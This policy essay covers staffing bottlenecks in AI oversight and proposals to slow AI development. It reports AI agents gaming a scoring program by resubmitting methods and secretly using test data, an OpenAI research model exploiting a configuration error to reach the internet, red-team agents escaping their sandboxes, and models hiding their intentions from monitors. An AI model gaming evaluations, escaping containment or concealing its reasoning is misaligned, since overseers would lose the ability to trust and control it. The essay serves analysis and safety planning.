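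NIST would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month to keep that promise, and it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have managed 5,300. Since the target of 6,200 implies about 2,950 new flaws a month, that team would have cleared the backlog in five and a half months, around mid-November, only about six weeks after the deadline. But NIST's team was still in training and had other work.

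Since then the number of new flaws has grown. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 in 2026, or 5,000 a month, so NIST would have to equal its record every month to keep the backlog from growing. The inspector general recommended that NIST calculate fewer severity scores. Scoring and product lists took about 80% of the analysts' time, and product lists alone took more than half, so scoring took less than 30%. By Amdahl's law, dropping scoring completely would make the analysts at most 1.4 times faster.

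CISA, the cyber defence agency, started adding details to records of software flaws itself in May 2024. This could have reduced NIST's workload, but the two agencies did not coordinate and had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work by the end of 2025.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add details to every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database and now gives priority to those that meet certain criteria. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reported that NIST also stopped routinely processing its backlog of flaws from before March 2026. This shortens NIST's queue, but organisations that need the missing details now have to work them out themselves or buy them. ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’* reported that NIST asked outsiders in August how to modernise the database.

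AI can also fill such a database with false entries. The security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from a single source, all of which had reached the official database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

### Trials of AI in oversight work

If checking is the bottleneck, AI might do some of it. The inspector general tried this on a small scale. Three of its cybersecurity specialists rated the severity of 69 flaws. Two specialists rated each flaw, and their ratings matched for only eight (12%). An AI model was about as inconsistent.

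That test is strict because a rating has eight parts and all of them had to match. If two people agreed on each part 77% of the time, independently of the other parts, they would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time (0.77 to the power 8). NIST also pointed out that its own analysts train for months. Even so, some of the disagreement comes from incomplete public information about a flaw, so AI might only produce inconsistent scores faster.

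In May 2025 the FDA announced that, in a pilot using AI to help review drugs, a reviewer had finished in minutes tasks that used to take three days. The FDA based this claim on the reviewer's account, not on a comparison of approval times. In June it gave staff an AI assistant called Elsa. In July, CNN quoted employees who said that Elsa had invented studies and that they had to check what it wrote.

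In 2025, Anthropic tested AI investigators on a model that researchers had given a hidden goal. A single investigator discovered the goal in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigators. Newer models may do better, but at these rates, an AI investigator that finds nothing wrong provides little reassurance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported better results in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The team, mostly from Anthropic, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten known faults out of small models. The faults included deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods and trained the model for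 about 30 minutes each time, and a separate program scored the results.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults the researchers addressed.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods contain some random error, the highest score will on average be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error.

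The agents were still cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models. They tried about 150 methods in that time. A researcher proposed one method in eight hours, which cost $1,200.

### Whether AI removes the staffing limit

These costs are the best argument that AI could remove the staffing limit. An agency that can't hire 50 testers could perhaps rent thousands of hours of AI work. But the alignment study chose faults that people had already built tests to measure. Where there is no agreed test, as with the bias standard in Europe, an agency would have no test score to guide its AI agents.

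The saving also depends on how long people take to check the results and how often they have to redo them. Suppose an official needs 10 hours to write an assessment and two hours to check one drafted by AI. If 30% of the drafts are so poor that the official has to start again, the average is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 hours. The official can finish twice as many assessments as before, whereas they could finish five times as many if every draft were usable. If 80% of the drafts fail, AI saves no time.

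Reviewers must also be skilled enough to notice mistakes, and such people are already scarce. In the alignment study, the team detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had to approve each method's code, and it might miss the same mistakes as the agents. An agency that uses a developer's model to judge that developer's products has the same problem and also a conflict of interest.

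Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision. If the AI Office restricts a model, the provider can challenge the restriction in court, where officials will have to explain their evidence. An AI system can help prepare that explanation but cannot be held accountable for errors in it.

AI therefore seems likely to let each qualified person do more, especially in searching documents, running established tests and sorting reports. It is much less likely to let an agency do without qualified people, and it may increase demand for the most experienced ones.

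### Brooks's law

Hiring more people can also cause a delay at first. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from five people to 10 raises the number of pairs who may need to communicate from 10 to 45.

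Suppose five experts are building a test and five newcomers join them. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half the experts' time. After that, all ten work at full speed.

| Work left for the five experts | Time without newcomers | Time with newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 person-months | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| 15 person-months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 20 person-months | 4 months | 3.5 months |

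In this example, hiring speeds up the project only if more than three months of work remain. The calculation leaves out the extra time spent on coordination, which would raise that threshold.

Brooks called his law a great oversimplification. For a regulator, it applies best to a single piece of work that is hard to divide and close to its deadline, such as a set of guidelines or a new test network. It applies much less to separate cases that arrive all year, such as drug applications, where more FDA reviewers did lead to faster approvals. NIST's analysts also handle separate cases, so adding more would eventually have helped. But a team that began in May and finished training in November was unlikely to meet a September deadline.

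### Questions to ask before funding a fix

A funder can ask the following questions about any proposal to speed up a step:

- What share of the total time does this step take now? Amdahl's law then gives the largest possible gain, whatever the new tool or team costs.
- Who receives the extra work, and how much more can they handle? The funder should ask them directly, since the people proposing the fix may not know.
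- Does the budget pay for that extra work? If volunteers or another agency will have to do it, part of the money should probably go to them.
- When will the fix begin to help? Hiring and training may take longer than the time left before the deadline.
- If AI will do the work, who will check it, how long will each check take, and who will answer for a mistake?
- What result will the funder count? Paying for flaws found rewards more reports, while paying for patches that users have installed gives the recipient a reason to deal with the later steps too.

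## Gaining time by postponing rules or slowing AI development

Even well-chosen fixes leave some gaps, because people can't learn a job or agree on a standard much faster than they already do. A government can then postpone its rules, or developers can slow AI development until the institutions are ready.

In a hypothetical case, testers need 24 months to prepare for a dangerous capability that developers will reach in 12. If the government postpones compulsory testing from month 12 to month 24, companies avoid a rule that nobody can apply yet, but for a year they can release models that nobody has tested for the danger. If developers work at half speed instead, they reach the capability in month 24, when the testers are ready.

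Postponing rules and slowing AI development put the risk on different people. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, companies gained time, while job applicants and patients had to wait longer for protection from faulty systems. A slowdown costs developers revenue and hurts people who would have benefited from better AI sooner. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A country that slows down could also lose its technical lead if rivals abroad keep going.

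### The argument for slowing down

The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions lag behind AI.
2. The lag makes serious harm more likely.
3. People would use extra time to catch up.
4. Slowing down is feasible.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the letter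 as a request to prepare for a slowdown that might be needed later. The signatories therefore accepted that the fourth premise was not yet true.

Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress now. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believed "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

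### Whether the lag is real and dangerous

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison fits the late European standards, but the White House's voluntary testing framework took only two months. The first premise, that institutions lag behind AI, is therefore true of standards and trained staff but much weaker for voluntary rules.

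Governments could also reduce the lag without slowing AI. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that research alone might take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risk. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. If the research does take decades, an extra year or two would not be enough to finish it, but could allow several rounds of revision. The approach suits voluntary commitments and official guidance better than laws with large fines, because a court needs to know what a company had to do at the time. The approach also assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from.

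The evidence for the second premise is mostly a forecast. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's judgement, and nobody has measured the probability.

More capable AI also helps defenders, so slowing its development could delay better protection. But open-source maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can repair, and a one-year delay could let them work through the backlog with the tools they have. A hospital waiting for a more reliable diagnostic system would lose more from the same delay.

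### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of that period's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to use the time to operate more carefully, align models with human values, learn what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly.

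Three delays in 2026 give some evidence of how companies use such time.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model |
| How long | Two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | 11 days, until 1 October | At least six weeks, until January |
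| Main work | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Attacks by its own agents on its defences, then repairs | Protection against theft, and alignment |
| Who decides when to resume | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that models were improving extremely fast and that the company needed to meet higher standards before continuing. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wanted the whole industry to agree on common standards but said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. OpenAI also began developing a system to alert staff within 30 minutes when a model's reasoning looks suspicious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that the system would need 20% more computing power. It may miss a model that has learned to hide its intentions, a problem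 OpenAI's researchers had found in 2025.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and get online, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

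Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Some of that work probably began before the company delayed its next model. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

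These pauses support the third premise for security inside companies but offer little support for it in public institutions, since none of the reported work gave a government more testers, legal powers or tests. Six weeks is also too short to add most of these. US federal agencies take 101 days on average to hire one person, and UK AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network. With one or two extra years, a testing body could build two to four such networks one after another and train people to run them. Even two years, though, is much less than the 41 months the first AI standard took from request to citation.

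The effect on AI itself also depends on the length of the delay. If the models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimates, an industry-wide stop of six weeks would leave it about 18% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a stop of one year would leave it 83% shorter. A pause by one company has a much smaller effect because its competitors keep working, and its own staff can recover some of the lost time if their other research continues.

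Outsiders also have trouble checking these pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one, and that the company kept releasing products. It accepted that something had probably changed, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay in a legal filing in October, where a false statement could bring penalties. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates and the repairs.

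### Whether developers can slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the main obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing even though all would prefer a slower pace.

Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each, but someone has to detect the racing and impose the penalty.

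The 2026 pauses show that companies will sometimes stop for a few weeks without such a penalty. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 7% the day the delay made headlines, but a stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the stock.

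A slowdown of a year or more is much harder. If rivals do not join a slowdown, it can delay the most advanced AI by no more than the original lead, however much the leaders slow down. Amodei put American companies six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would be at most a year. Suppose the lead is nine months. If American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers keep their pace, the Chinese developers catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans are nine months behind where they would have been. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese developers catch up after nine months, and the delay is again nine months.

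This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. But developers can train a model on the answers of a more advanced one, a method called distillation, so slowing American developers may also slow Chinese ones. Amodei wanted to stop unauthorised distillation and restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the American lead. These measures might also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

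Any shared limit also needs a measurement. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It considered perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers would have to agree on the text and how to divide it into pieces, since both choices change the result. A limit based mainly on perplexity might also miss the skills that worry testers most, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

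### Objections to slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded from these reactions that a slowdown was unlikely. Trump's position has some force if AI brings a lasting military or economic advantage, because a country that slows down alone could permanently lose that advantage, but it is a weaker reason to refuse talks about slowing down together.

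Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic give this view some support, since both companies acted without a common rule. But the company least worried about a danger, or shortest of money, is the least likely to pause, and its model could harm people who never chose to use it.

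David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned that heavy testing requirements hinder innovation. American drug reviews support part of his argument, because patients lost years of life waiting for useful medicines. How much testing hinders innovation depends on which models the tests cover and how long they take, so his warning is a stronger argument against testing every AI product than against testing a few of the most capable models.

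Other critics think the proposed slowdown is far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

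The same essay set out a small limit on using AI to build its successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged 14 days wholly inadequate and assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Over six generations, 14-day waits would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the time Amodei asked for. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.

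In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz questioned whether careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, as the whole plan assumes. If they can't, several short delays would postpone the danger without reducing it much.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their research and then wrote rules for it. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease.

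In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

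NIH set up its committee that October. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. The NIH committee held its first meeting the day after the conference, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

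The moratorium lasted only seven months. Scientists needed another 16 months to finish the rules, but most laboratories could work under the Asilomar recommendations in the meantime.

Several conditions made this possible. The scientists could name the experiments that worried them, so the rest of biology continued. Microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous organisms. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, and few companies yet had money at stake. Scientists who wanted to resume their experiments had a reason to agree on safeguards at the meeting.

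NIH's guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and the Asilomar participants largely set aside biological weapons. The scientists' public promise did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was then building a secret weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. Critics can take that as a sign that the rules were too strict, but it also shows that an institution can loosen early precautions as evidence arrives.

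Advanced AI is similar in that only a few organisations do the leading work, but they depend on investors and customers, so no public funder can stop them by withdrawing a grant. The dangerous work is also harder to separate from the rest, because one training run can improve both ordinary programming and hacking. Developers are still learning how to contain their agents, as OpenAI's tests showed in September. A narrow limit, such as a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, is closer to the 1974 moratorium than a general slowdown would be.

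### What makes a delay productive

A delay is more likely to produce results if it comes with a list of tasks with deadlines, a person or body responsible for them, and a condition for ending the delay.

| Delay | Work and dates | Who answers for it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium | A meeting early in 1975, then guidelines | The meeting's organisers and NIH | Agreement on safeguards |
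| AI Act's high-risk rules | Standards planned for the end of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC | A fixed date, even if standards are missing |
| OpenAI's September pause | Security tests and repairs, described afterwards | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement |
| Anthropic's training delay | Security and alignment work by January | Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement |

The list should name results that an outsider can check, such as "By 15 December, METR repeats the attacks that worked in October and reports how many still succeed." "Improve security" is too vague because it could describe almost any six weeks of work. If a public institution is also supposed to catch up, the list should include its tasks and the funding for them.

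The person responsible needs enough authority to finish the work. Naming the head of a standards committee achieves little if its members disagree and the head can't overrule them. In that case, the list should also include whoever will write a temporary rule if the committee misses its deadline.

The right condition for ending a delay depends on who benefits from the delay. Companies that save money while rules are postponed have a reason to prolong the postponement, so it needs a latest possible end date. It can also require them to prepare in the meantime, as the EU did when it gave extra time only to medical-device makers that had applied for certification by a deadline. A developer that pauses training loses ground to its rivals every week, which gives it a reason to resume too early. An outside evaluator should therefore confirm that the developer has met the condition before training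 resumes. Both kinds of delay also need a date for reviewing the condition, in case it proves impossible to meet.
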